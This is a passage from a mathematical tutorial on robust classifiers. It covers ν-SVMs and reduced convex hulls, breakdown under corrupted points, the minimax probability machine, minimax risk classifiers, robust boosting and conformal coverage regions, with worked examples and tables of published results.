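Lowering ν enlarges the reduced hulls until they touch. At that value and below, p and q can coincide, so w is zero and there is no classifier. In the six-point example, a cap of c puts the facing sides at 2 − 3.5c and −2 + c. They meet at c = 8/9, which corresponds to ν = 3/8, so the usable range is 3/8 < ν ≤ 1. If the full hulls are disjoint, the lower end of the range is zero. There may also be no usable value of ν. Chang and Lin, in *Training ν-Support Vector Classifiers*, give the example of a negative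 point at 1 between positive points at 0 and 2. The negative class has only one point, so the cap cannot be less than 1, and at a cap of 1 the hulls overlap. Barbero, Takeda and López (2015), in *Geometric Intuition and Algorithms for Eν–SVM*, study an extended version, discussed in a later section, that also works for overlapping reduced hulls.

Within the usable range, the nu-SVM and the C-SVM produce the same classifiers. Fixing ρ at its optimal value and dividing w, b and every ξᵢ by it turns the nu-SVM problem into the C-SVM problem with C = 1/(ρm), which is 1/7 in the example. The corresponding ν never increases as C grows, but it can stay constant. In one four-point example of Chang and Lin, every C from 4/3 to 4 corresponds to ν = ½. They also note that neither parameter can be calculated from the other without solving one of the two problems. The choice between the methods is a matter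 of convenience, and ν has the advantage that a user can interpret it before training.

### Finding the closest points

The search for the closest points in the hard-margin example also works for reduced hulls, as Bennett and Bredensteiner pointed out, with each current point now moving towards corners of its reduced hull. A reduced hull can have far more corners than there are training points, so listing them is impractical, but the corner furthest towards the other class is easy to find. We sort the training points of the class by score and give the maximum weight to those nearest the other class until the weights add up to one. The last point to receive weight may get less than the maximum.

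In the example, the search starts from the class means, (0.83, 1) and (−1.67, 1), which are 2.5 apart. With a cap of ½, the corner is the average of the two points furthest towards the other class. For the positive class, these are the stray point and either of the other two. Choosing (2, 0) gives the corner (0.25, 0.5), and the distance falls all the way to it, so the search moves there. For the negative class, the corner in the new direction is (−1.5, 0.5), and the best move again goes all the way to the corner. The current points are now 1.75 apart, which equals the margin between the reduced hulls in the horizontal direction, so the search stops after two moves.

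With a kernel, the algorithm performs the same steps using only inner products. The full table of inner products has m² entries, which is too many for large training sets. Chang and Lin therefore adapted decomposition, a technique that optimises a few weights at a time while holding the others fixed. In their timing comparison, their method was competitive with existing methods for the C-SVM.

### From single points to averages

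If both classes have n = m/2 points, the ordinary mean gives each point a weight of 1/n, and the cap on the weights, 2/(νm), equals 1/(νn). The reduced hull therefore contains every weighted mean of the class in which no point has more than 1/ν times its ordinary weight. This limit is 1.5 times the ordinary weight when ν = 2/3 and ten times when ν = 0.1, in which case a tenth of the class can carry all the weight.

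Each reweighting is a probability distribution over the training points, so the nu-SVM also guards against a set of distributions, called an ambiguity set. *Support vector machines based on convex risk functions* (2017) describes the dual of a wider group of SVMs as compatible with this distributionally robust view.

The same idea appears in finance as conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. Takeda and Sugiyama, in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, made the connection in 2008. To derive it, hold w and b fixed and vary only ρ. Raising ρ slightly changes the objective at a rate of −ν plus the fraction of points that fall short of ρ. The best ρ is therefore the one at which this fraction reaches ν. If νm is a whole number, the objective is then

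½‖w‖² − ν × (average of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) over the νm points where it is lowest).

Dividing a score by ‖w‖ gives a signed distance, which is negative for points on the wrong side. The nu-SVM chooses the boundary that maximizes the average signed distance of the νm worst points. If the reduced hulls are δ apart, this average is δ/2. That follows from setting the expression above equal to the dual value −(ν²/8)δ² and using ‖w‖ = νδ/2.

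In the example, the four worst signed distances from the line x₁ = 0 are −1.5, 1, 2 and 2. Their average is 0.875, half of 1.75. For the halfway line at −0.625, the four worst are −0.875, 0.375, 1.375 and 1.375, and their average is 0.5625. In a later paper with the same title, Takeda contrasts this averaging with the hard-margin SVM, which depends only on the worst training point and is therefore more sensitive to an outlier.

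This guarantee is weaker than the one for full hulls. A corner of a full hull can be written as a weighted average only by giving it a weight of one, so any cap below one excludes it from the reduced hull. All six points in the example are corners, so none of them lies in its own class's reduced hull. Five are still on the correct side of the boundary, but the guarantee doesn't cover any of them individually because it applies to averages, as it did for the sets of class means in the first section.

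Even the reduced hulls may not lie entirely on the correct sides of the nu-SVM's boundary. If the stray point is at (−3, 1), the positive reduced hull reaches from x₁ = 2 to x₁ = −0.5, while the negative one still ends at x₁ = −1.5. The halfway line x₁ = −1 separates them, but the nu-SVM's boundary is still x₁ = 0, which cuts through the positive set. Only the statement about the average of the worst νm points still holds after the change of offset, and here that average is 0.5.

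A statistical bound partly makes up for the loss. Takeda shows that if the reduced hulls are disjoint and all inputs lie in a ball, then with high probability the error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most ν plus a second term. This term is smaller when there are more training points and when the worst points are, on average, further on the correct side of the boundary. The bound is always at least ν, so it is weak when the classes overlap heavily and force ν to be large.

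### Corrupted training points

The nu-SVM tolerates the stray point at (−1.5, 1), but moving this point left also moves the positive reduced hull left. When the point reaches (−5, 1), the two reduced hulls touch and w becomes zero, so one bad point in six is enough to leave no usable classifier.

*Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) analyses a variant that can discard training points. The robust (ν, μ)-SVM removes up to a fraction μ of them, chosen so that the remaining reduced hulls are as far apart as possible, and caps each remaining point's weight at 2/((ν − μ)m). This is equivalent to ignoring the μm worst points and averaging over the next (ν − μ)m.

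In the example, μ = 1/6 permits one removal, and ν = ½ gives a cap of 1. Removing the stray point leaves the hulls 3 apart, farther than any other removal does. The boundary is again vertical, but its offset is not unique, because at a cap of 1 the point (−1, 1) has the maximum weight and may fall short of the required score. Every vertical line from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 0.5 is optimal, including the boundary before the point was corrupted, x₁ = 0.5. This range stays the same however far left the stray point moves.

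The breakdown point measures how much corruption a method withstands. It is the largest fraction of training points that someone can replace with arbitrary ones without being able to make the result grow beyond every limit. For the median of a list of numbers it is just under one half. Let r be the smaller class's share of the original data, and suppose that μ < r/2. Kanamori and colleagues prove that w withstands the replacement of μm points if and only if

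ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ).

The condition follows from counting the genuine points. In the worst case, all μm corrupted points are in the smaller class, and the method removes μm genuine points from that class instead of the corrupted ones. This leaves (r − 2μ)m genuine points, each with a weight of at most 2/((ν − μ)m). If these weights can add up to one, the closest point can avoid the corrupted points. Otherwise some weight must go to the corrupted points, and moving them far enough away makes the distance between the hulls, and with it w, arbitrarily large.

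In the example with μ = 1/6, the right-hand side is 1/3, so ν = ½ just satisfies the condition and ν = 2/3 violates it. With ν = 2/3 the cap is also 2/3. If the corrupted point lies far to the right, the method can increase the distance by removing (2, 0). The corrupted point must then have a weight of at least 1/3 in the closest point.

Since μ must be below r/2, two classes of equal size can withstand just under 25% corrupted points. With a bounded kernel, such as the Gaussian, the result extends to b if the inequality is strict. For unbounded kernels, including the plain inner product, the proof for b also requires 2μ < ν − μ. Combining the two inequalities gives μ < r/3, or just under 17% for classes of equal size.

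Kanamori and colleagues tested the condition on two interleaved spirals, replacing some of the positive points with random outliers and repeating the experiment 30 times for each pair of parameters. With a Gaussian kernel, the largest values of w and b occurred where the parameters violated the inequality, and the worst test error there was close to 50%, no better than guessing. This agrees well with the theory, although the theorem concerns the best possible solution, which the experiments may not have found. Choosing which points to remove makes the problem non-convex, and the algorithm they used is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, which its own steps cannot improve.

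The definition of breakdown also leaves out the collapse of w to zero that the stray point at (−5, 1) causes in the ordinary nu-SVM, because it counts only results that grow without limit. Zhao, Yu and Liu describe a more general definition, due to Genton and Lucas, under which an estimator breaks down once the uncorrupted observations no longer affect it. Under that definition, the collapse counts as a breakdown when the stray point is further left than (−5, 1), because the reduced hulls then overlap and w stays at zero even if the five genuine points move slightly.

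## Ellipsoids from means and covariances: the minimax probability machine

Full and reduced convex hulls depend on the positions of individual training points. In *Minimax Probability Machine* (2001), Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed a classifier that needs only the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each class. The covariance matrix records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. For any weights w, the mean score of the class is w·μ + b, and the variance of its scores is wᵀΣw.

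Many different distributions have the same mean and covariance, and the minimax probability machine (MPM) makes no choice among them. Its ambiguity set for a class contains them all. The MPM looks for the linear boundary with the best worst case:

maximise α over w, b and α, subject to

P(w·x + b > 0) ≥ α for every distribution with mean μ₊ and covariance Σ₊,

P(w·x + b < 0) ≥ α for every distribution with mean μ₋ and covariance Σ₋.

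If the means and covariances are right, at least a fraction α of the inputs in each class fall on the correct side, whatever the shape of the two distributions.

### The Chebyshev bound

Each constraint covers infinitely many distributions, but the one-sided Chebyshev inequality reduces it to a single formula. Suppose the positive class's scores have standard deviation σ and mean dσ, with d > 0, so that the boundary is d standard deviations from the mean. Then at most 1/(1 + d²) of the class is on the wrong side.

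To prove this, let Z be a score minus the mean score. An error means that Z ≤ −dσ. For any u > 0, every error therefore has (Z − u)² ≥ (dσ + u)². The average of (Z − u)² over the whole class is σ² + u², so

P(error) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(dσ + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ/d, where it equals 1/(1 + d²).

No better bound is possible, because one distribution reaches it. That distribution puts a fraction 1/(1 + d²) of the class exactly on the boundary, which counts as an error, and gives all the other inputs a score σ/d above the mean. The scores then have mean dσ and variance σ², as required. The inputs can vary in all the other directions as Σ requires without changing their scores, so the bound is tight for any number of measurements.

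Lanckriet and colleagues use an equivalent multivariate form, where d is the shortest Mahalanobis distance from the class mean to the wrong side of the boundary. The Mahalanobis distance of x from μ is √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), which measures distance in units of the class's spread in each direction.

### Growing ellipsoids

The worst-case error is at most 1 − α exactly when d is at least κ = √(α/(1 − α)). Solving for α gives

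α = κ²/(1 + κ²).

With σ₊ = √(wᵀΣ₊w) and σ₋ = √(wᵀΣ₋w), the two constraints become

w·μ₊ + b ≥ κσ₊ and −(w·μ₋ + b) ≥ κσ₋.

Adding them removes b and leaves w·(μ₊ − μ₋) ≥ κ(σ₊ + σ₋). Doubling w doubles both sides, so we can fix the left side at 1. The largest κ is then one divided by the minimum of this problem:

minimise √(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w) subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1.

This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that involves the lengths of vectors and has efficient standard solvers. Lanckriet and colleagues say that solving it takes about as much computation as solving the SVM. Their own algorithm alternates between calculating σ₊ and σ₋ for the current w and solving a least-squares problem to find the w that minimises wᵀΣ₊w/σ₊ + wᵀΣ₋w/σ₋ under the same constraint.

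In the workshop slides *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, El Ghaoui (2002) compares this with Fisher's discriminant analysis, a much older method that minimises σ₊² + σ₋² under the same constraint. Fisher's method requires solving only one least-squares problem, but it provides no clear way to choose b and has no clear probabilistic interpretation.

The points within Mahalanobis distance κ of a class mean form an ellipsoid, and the lowest score in the positive ellipsoid is w·μ₊ + b − κσ₊. The first constraint therefore places the whole positive ellipsoid on the positive side, and the second does the same for the negative one. As κ increases from zero, the ellipsoids grow from single points at the means until they touch at the largest feasible κ, where the boundary is their common tangent. In El Ghaoui's example with two tilted ellipses, this happens at κ = 2.87, which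 gives a worst-case accuracy of 89%. The SVM instead keeps the sets fixed and maximises the gap between them.

In a simpler example, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the variance is 1 in every direction. The ellipsoids are discs of radius κ, which touch at the origin when κ = 2. The boundary is the line x₁ = 0 and α is 4/5, so the worst-case error is 20%. In the positive class, the worst distribution has 20% of its inputs at x₁ = 0 and 80% at x₁ = 2.5. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the same boundary misclassifies only 2.3% of inputs.

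If the classes were assumed to be Gaussian, the accuracy would be Φ(κ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ(κ) also increases with κ, so the same w and b would be optimal and only the stated accuracy would be higher.

The covariances affect the direction of the boundary. Suppose the means differ by (4, 2), and in both classes the first measurement has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. Weights along the line between the means, w = (2, 1), give κ = 1.21 and a worst-case accuracy of 60%. The MPM weights, w = (1, 2), rely more on the less noisy measurement and give κ = 1.41 and a worst-case accuracy of 67%.

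An ellipsoid with α = 80% can contain almost none of its class. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of a class's inputs from their mean equals the number of measurements. For Gaussian inputs with 20 measurements, the ellipsoid for α = 80%, which has size κ = 2, contains fewer than one input in 20,000. The 80% refers to all inputs on the correct side of the boundary, most of which are outside the ellipsoid. As with the SVM, the classifier can predict well without the set covering the class.

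### Worst-case and measured accuracy

Lanckriet and colleagues tested the MPM on five data sets. They split each one at random into 90% training and 10% test data, repeated this 50 times and averaged the results. They used both a linear boundary and a Gaussian kernel. With the kernel, the means and covariances are those of the points mapped into feature space.

| Data set | α, linear | MPM accuracy, linear | SVM accuracy, linear | α, Gaussian kernel | MPM accuracy, Gaussian kernel | SVM accuracy, Gaussian kernel |
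|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 33.0% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 86.7% |

The MPM did about as well as the SVM. It was more accurate on three of the five data sets when both used a linear boundary, and on two when both used the Gaussian kernel. Its test accuracy was above α every time, often by a wide margin. The 31.2% guarantee on Pima is useless, because tossing a fair coin for each input would guarantee 50% in both classes.

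Twonorm is an artificial dataset. Like the example above, it has two Gaussian classes with unit spread and means 4 apart, but in 20 dimensions. The true value of α is therefore 80%, and the best possible accuracy is 97.7%.

The Gaussian formula Φ(κ) predicts the accuracy much better than α does on some of the real data. For the linear boundary on Pima, α = 31.2% corresponds to κ = 0.67 and a Gaussian accuracy of 75%, close to the measured 73.8%. On Sonar, the formula predicts 90%, but the MPM reached 75.1%, probably because the covariances were poorly estimated from fewer than 200 training inputs with 60 measurements per input.

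### When the means and covariances are estimates

In practice, users replace the true means and covariances with estimates from the training data, and α is then no longer a guarantee. For the six points from the section on convex hulls, the MPM boundary is x₁ = −2/9 and α is 169/187, or about 90%, but three points per class are too few to guarantee that accuracy.

The problem is extreme when there are more measurements than training points, because there is then usually a direction in which the training points of each class do not vary but the two means differ. Both σ₊ and σ₋ are zero in that direction, so κ is infinite and α is 100%. This would happen for any two people in the earlier face recognition experiments with five training photographs per person.

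Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, address estimation errors with a simple modification of the input data. El Ghaoui's slides give the details. Assume that the true mean of each class is within Mahalanobis distance r of the estimate, and that the true covariance matrix is within a distance s of the estimated one. In the worst case, the variance is larger by s in every direction, so one adds s to each diagonal entry of Σ and solves the ordinary MPM problem. The worst mean is r standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the worst-case error is

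1/(1 + (κ − r)²), as long as κ > r.

Errors in the covariances can therefore change the boundary, but if r is the same for both classes, errors in the means only weaken the guarantee. The same allowance also covers means that move by up to r after training.

The guarantee weakens quickly as r and s grow. In El Ghaoui's example, setting r = 1.87 reduces κ from 2.87 to 1 and the worst-case accuracy from 89% to 50%. For the discs with means 4 apart, setting r = 0.5 raises the worst-case error from 20% to 31%, and adding s = 0.44 raises it to 42%.

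The user still has to choose r and s. Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017), in *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, instead use high-probability bounds on the estimation errors. The class with less certain estimates then gets a stronger correction, and their experiments suggest that this improves predictions when data are scarce. Jagarlapudi (2010), in *Learning Algorithms Using Chance-Constrained Programs*, derives two confidence sets for the means and covariances that also lead to second-order cone programs.

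Knowing the estimation errors may not be enough for an MPM to beat a well-tuned SVM. In *Minimax Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott measured the actual errors by comparing the training moments with the test moments, and gave them to a linear MPM. They compared it with a linear nu-SVM that has a separate ν for each class, chosen by cross-validation on the training data alone. They scored each classifier by the larger of its two class error rates, whose worst case the MPM minimises. The SVM was better on 8 of 11 data sets, most clearly on thyroid disease (19.7% against 38.7%). When they kept only a tenth of the negative training points, the MPM was better on 6 of the 11.

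Davenport and colleagues describe their MPM results as the best the method can achieve. This claim seems too strong, since the values of r and s that match the actual estimation errors don't necessarily give the lowest test error. They also left out kernels because they had found the MPM unstable with respect to the kernel parameters.

### Ellipsoids of a chosen size

The MPM always gives both classes the same worst-case error. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine*, let the two errors differ and weight them by how common the classes are. Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya (2007), in *Maximum Margin Classifiers with Specified False Positive and False Negative Error Rates*, leave the choice to the user, who sets the highest acceptable error rate for each class. The formula κ = √(α/(1 − α)) turns these rates into two sizes, κ₊ and κ₋, and the classifier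 solves

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·μ₊ + b ≥ 1 + κ₊σ₊ and −(w·μ₋ + b) ≥ 1 + κ₋σ₋.

The first constraint requires a score of at least 1 everywhere in the positive ellipsoid, and the second requires a score of at most −1 everywhere in the negative one. This is the hard-margin SVM with ellipsoids in place of convex hulls. Its dual is again the minimum-distance problem, which Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya solve with an iterative algorithm.

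In the example with means 4 apart, suppose a user accepts errors on up to 20% of the positive inputs and 50% of the negative ones. Then κ₊ = 2 and κ₋ = 1, so the positive disc reaches left to x₁ = 0 and the negative disc reaches right to x₁ = −1. The margin is 1 and the boundary is x₁ = −0.5. The margin lowers the worst-case errors to 14% and 31%, below the user's limits. With a limit of 10% for both classes, both discs have radius 3 and overlap, so there is no solution.

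When κ₊ and κ₋ are equal, increasing their shared value from zero moves this method from one simpler classifier towards another. At zero, the ellipsoids are the two class means, and the boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. As the ellipsoids grow until they touch, the boundary approaches the MPM's.

Maldonado, Carrasco and López (2019), in *Regularized minimax probability machine*, compared these methods on 16 data sets, using the better of a linear and a Gaussian kernel for each. They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. The maximum-margin version averaged 85.6, the MPM 83.6 and the SVM 81.6. Much of the SVM's deficit comes from two data sets, Yeast4 and Flare, in which fewer than 5% of the examples belong to the smaller class.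 Without them, the maximum-margin version averages 86.5, the MPM 84.7 and the SVM 84.8.

In the winning version, however, Maldonado and colleagues used the error rates as tuning parameters rather than guarantees. They chose both values of α by cross-validation from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For the linear version on Yeast4, the best choice was 0.2 for both classes, which guarantees only 20% accuracy and gives ellipsoids that extend just half a standard deviation from the means. The values of α adjust the direction and position of the boundary, much as C does in the C-SVM.

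Maldonado and colleagues also propose a regularised MPM, which minimises ½‖w‖² + C/(1 + κ²) to balance the margin against the worst-case error. It averaged 85.1, but the problem is no longer convex, and training took up to 17 minutes, compared with about three seconds for the ordinary MPM.

When the error rate is fixed, the choice of bound also affects the decision boundary. Limiting errors to 20% requires κ = 2 under the Chebyshev bound but only κ = 0.84 if the classes are Gaussian. In *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, Maldonado, López and colleagues therefore develop Gaussian versions of two MPM variants for data that are close to Gaussian.

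An ellipsoid can also represent part of a class. Jagarlapudi groups the training points into clusters and imposes one constraint per cluster instead of one per point. This made training up to 10,000 times faster than the best methods at the time.

### Constraints on other averages

A mean and a covariance are averages of the measurements and of their products. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, generalise the idea to averages of any bounded functions of the input and its label, called features. Let Φ(x, y) be the list of features, τ the list of their averages over the training data and λ a list of tolerances. The ambiguity set is

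U = all distributions p of inputs and labels with |E_p[Φ(x, y)] − τ| ≤ λ for every feature,

where E_p is the average under p. A minimax risk classifier (MRC) has the lowest worst-case error probability over U among all possible rules, including rules that assign labels at random. This optimal rule turns out to depend on the input only through a weighted sum of the features, and a convex problem gives the weights. The problem includes a penalty on each weight in proportion to the feature's tolerance, so features with uncertain averages have less influence.

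The tolerances deal with the estimation errors that undermine the MPM's α. For m features with values between −1 and 1, and n independent training examples, Mazuelas and colleagues show that

λ = √(2 log(2m/δ)/n)

is large enough for U to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 features and 10,000 examples, a tolerance of 0.046 gives 95% confidence. The optimal value of the training problem, called the minimax risk, is then an upper bound on the error rate for new inputs. A second convex problem gives a lower bound. With sufficiently rich features, the error rate also converges to the lowest possible one as the training set grows, which is not true of the MPM in general.

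The members of U also specify how common the classes are, so the minimax risk bounds the overall error, not the error in each class as the MPM's α does.

Some earlier methods used similar constraints but allowed only distributions whose inputs are exactly the training inputs, each with equal probability. *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (2020) points out that such a set of distributions never contains the true distribution when the training set is finite, so it cannot provide this kind of bound.

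MRCs take a lot of computation to train on large data sets. The training problem is a linear program with n(2ᵏ − 1) constraints for n training examples and k classes, or about 61 million for 60,000 images of ten digits. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, start with a few constraints and features and add others only when the current solution violates them. This made training up to 10 times faster on large data sets in general and about 100 times faster on those with many classes.

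### Robust minimax boosting

Boosting combines many simple rules, such as small decision trees, into one accurate classifier. AdaBoost, the best-known method, is sensitive to wrong labels in the training data. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) presents RMBoost, which applies the minimax approach to this problem.

Each simple rule hⱼ predicts +1 or −1, so y·hⱼ(x) is 1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong. Let aⱼ be the average of this product over the training data. The ambiguity set contains all distributions under which the average is within λ of aⱼ for every rule. RMBoost gives rule j a weight θⱼ and predicts +1 with probability ½ + Σθⱼhⱼ(x), where the sum must stay between −½ and ½. The probability of an error on (x, y) is then ½ − yΣθⱼhⱼ(x). Averaging this over a distribution in the set gives at most

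½ − Σθⱼaⱼ + λΣ|θⱼ|.

RMBoost chooses the weights that minimise this bound by solving a linear program, and Mazuelas and Álvarez prove that no other rule has a lower worst-case error.

Suppose three rules are each right on two-thirds of 100 training examples, and on every input exactly one of them disagrees with the other two. If the majority is right on all the training examples, each aⱼ is 1/3. With λ = 0.1, the best weights are ½ each, which gives a majority vote, and the bound is ½ − ½ + 0.15 = 15%. The bound for a single rule would be 38%.

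The value 0.1 is 1/√n, the default that Mazuelas and Álvarez use in all their experiments. It is too small for a strict guarantee. For 95% confidence with three rules and 100 examples, the formula above requires λ = 0.31, and the bound rises to 46%. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls to 4.6%.

Wrong labels affect the method only through the averages aⱼ. If a fraction P of the labels are wrong, each average changes by at most 2P. If every label has the same chance P of being wrong, all the averages shrink by the factor 1 − 2P, and with enough data the best weights stay the same. Mazuelas and Álvarez also bound the effect of arbitrary label errors, including labels changed by an adversary. Compared with training on unlimited clean data, the error rate rises by at most 2P + λ + ε times the total change in the weights, plus a term for inexact optimisation, where ε is the largest sampling error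 in the averages.

The experiments used eight data sets, with and without random flips of 10% of the training labels. The table shows error rates.

| Data set | AdaBoost | RMBoost | Minimax risk | AdaBoost, 10% flipped | RMBoost, 10% flipped | Minimax risk, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 20% | 22% | 20% | 22% | 22% | 24% |
| German | 24% | 27% | 26% | 30% | 27% | 29% |
| Blood | 24% | 20% | 24% | 27% | 22% | 28% |
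| Credit | 14% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| Diabetes | 27% | 26% | 25% | 31% | 27% | 28% |
| Raisin | 15% | 12% | 14% | 19% | 14% | 19% |
| QSAR | 14% | 15% | 17% | 19% | 20% | 23% |
| Climate | 8.5% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 12% | 9.5% | 15% |

With clean labels, both methods average about 18%. Flipped labels raise AdaBoost's average to 22% and RMBoost's to 20%. The results typically vary by two to five percentage points between repetitions, so the differences on single data sets mean little, but the smaller increase for RMBoost is fairly consistent. RMBoost is slower than AdaBoost on large training sets.

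The minimax risk is much closer to the measured error than the MPM's bound is. On the diabetes data, the minimax risk is 25% and the measured error is 26%, whereas the linear MPM had a bound of 69% on Pima and a measured error of 26%. This is partly because the averages of y·hⱼ(x) are directly related to error rates, while a covariance gives little information about how many inputs lie beyond a boundary. The small default λ also narrows the gap, but it removes the guarantee. With clean labels, the measured error exceeds the minimax risk by one or two points on three of the eight data sets. The bound applies to the rule that assigns labels at random, but practitioners usually prefer the version that always picks the more probable label. In theory, that version can make up to twice as many errors, although Mazuelas and Álvarez report that it often makes no more.

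## Confidence regions with a stated coverage

An MPM ellipsoid can guarantee 80% accuracy while containing almost none of its class. A more direct way to protect a class is to use a set that contains most of it, such as the 95% regions that Kanamori and colleagues give as an example.

### From coverage to an error rate

Suppose that U₊ contains a new positive input with probability at least 95%, and that U₋ does the same for negative inputs. If a boundary has all of U₊ on its positive side and all of U₋ on its negative side, then the classifier it defines errs on at most 5% of each class.

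A positive input inside U₊ gets the correct label, so every misclassified positive input lies outside U₊. At most 5% of positive inputs lie outside U₊, so at most 5% are misclassified. The same holds for the negative class. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the two classes' error rates, so it is also at most 5%, whatever the class proportions.

Hong, Huang and Lam (2017), in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, prove the same statement for decisions in general. If a decision meets a requirement at every point of a set with 95% coverage, it meets the requirement with probability at least 95%. This result does not depend on the margin or require a known mean or covariance, so the remaining task is to build a region whose coverage is known.

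### Setting the size with held-out points

Counting how many training points fall inside a region overstates its coverage if the same points determined its shape. Hong and colleagues therefore split the data. They use the first part to fix the shape by choosing a function t(x) that measures how far out x lies. For an ellipsoid, t(x) is the Mahalanobis distance from the sample mean. For a polytope, such as a convex hull, it is the factor by which the polytope must be scaled around an interior point for its boundary to reach x. If a class consists of several clusters, one can fit an ellipsoid to each and let t(x) be the smallest of the distances.

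The region is then the set of all x with t(x) ≤ s, and the second part of the data determines s. The simplest choice is the largest value of t among the n held-out points. Let q be the distance within which exactly 95% of the class lies. The region has at least 95% coverage if s is at least q, so it falls short only when all n held-out points are closer than q. Each point is closer with probability 0.95, independently of the others, so this happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. To keep that below 5% requires

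n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

or 59 points. The two uses of 5% mean different things. The coverage concerns new inputs, while the confidence concerns the held-out sample, which may by bad luck contain no distant points.

With more data, a smaller s is enough. With 93 held-out points, s can be the second-largest distance, because the probability that at most one of them lies beyond q is just under 5%. With 1,000, it can be the 39th-largest. The average coverage falls from 98.3% with 59 points to 96.1% with 1,000, so the region includes less unnecessary space.

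Raising the coverage takes far more data than raising the confidence. Hong and colleagues calculate that 99% coverage with 95% confidence requires 299 points and 99.9% coverage with the same confidence requires 2,995, whereas 95% coverage with 99.9% confidence requires only 135. A classifier needs a region for each class. With two classes and 59 held-out points per class, both regions reach 95% coverage with a probability of about 90%. Using 72 points per class raises this probability to 95%.

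The calculation does not depend on the number of measurements per input, even though the convex hull of a million points can have almost no coverage in 100 dimensions. A hull stops at its outermost points, while the calibrated region expands until it covers enough of the held-out points. Hong and colleagues also compare their method with scenario generation, which imposes a requirement only at sampled points, as the hard-margin SVM does at its training points. For 95% reliability with 95% confidence, scenario generation needs 336 samples for a decision consisting of 11 numbers and 2,331 for one consisting of 100.

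Fifty-nine points are enough to give a region of any shape its stated coverage. But if the shape is badly chosen, the region may have to be very large, and the guarantee for a classifier also requires the two regions to be disjoint.

### Coverage on average

Conformal prediction, a popular method for adding error bars to machine learning models, uses the same ranking but gives a weaker guarantee. In its split version, s is the k-th smallest of n held-out distances, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 points, s is the largest distance. If the inputs are interchangeable, the distance of a new one exceeds s with probability 1/20, by the same argument as in Efron's identity.

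The 95% coverage is an average over both held-out samples and new inputs, so the coverage for one particular sample may be lower. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) points out that the coverage for a particular sample follows a beta distribution. With 19 held-out points, it is below 95% with a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, and below 90% with a probability of 14%. Someone who will build one classifier from one sample presumably wants a stronger guarantee, that the coverage for that sample is at least 95% with 95% probability, which requires 59 points. With 999 points, the distinction hardly matters because the coverage has a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

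Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) use the name "conformal robust optimization" in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* for methods that put such sets into a robust optimisation problem. The typical application starts with a forecast of some quantity, such as grocery demand, and surrounds it with a set sized by past forecast errors. The decision then guards against the worst demand in that set. For a classifier, the label replaces the information behind the forecast, and the input replaces the demand.

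Recent methods also adapt the shape of the set to the decision, which makes it more important to split the data. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, search for the polytope that gives the lowest worst-case cost at 90% coverage. The search favours polytopes that happen to suit the points it uses, so setting the size on those points makes the set too small. In the experiments, coverage could then drop below 90%. Resetting the size on fresh data brought coverage back to about 90% at little extra cost.

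### Regions that overlap although the classes hardly do

If a class is Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, its natural confidence region is a ball around the mean. The table gives the radius needed for 95% coverage, the distance between the means of two such classes at which their balls become disjoint, and the error rate of the boundary halfway between the means at that distance.

| Measurements per input | Radius of the ball | Distance between the means | Actual error rate |
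|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.92 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 4.90 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 8.56 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 11.15 | 22.30 | less than 10⁻²⁶% |

The guarantee is 5% in every row. In 100 dimensions, it is available only when the classes are so far apart that errors almost never happen.

In any number of dimensions, a plane 1.645 from the mean has 95% of the class on its near side. Two classes with means 3.29 apart therefore have a boundary with a 5% error rate. In the earlier example with means 4 apart, the halfway boundary misclassifies only 2.3% of each class. Yet the 95% balls overlap in two dimensions, and in 100 dimensions each contains the other class's mean. Lowering the coverage until the balls just touch, at radius 2, does not help much. In two dimensions, such a ball contains 86% of its class, so the guarantee allows 14% errors. In 100 dimensions, it contains almost none of its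 class, so the guarantee allows almost 100% errors.

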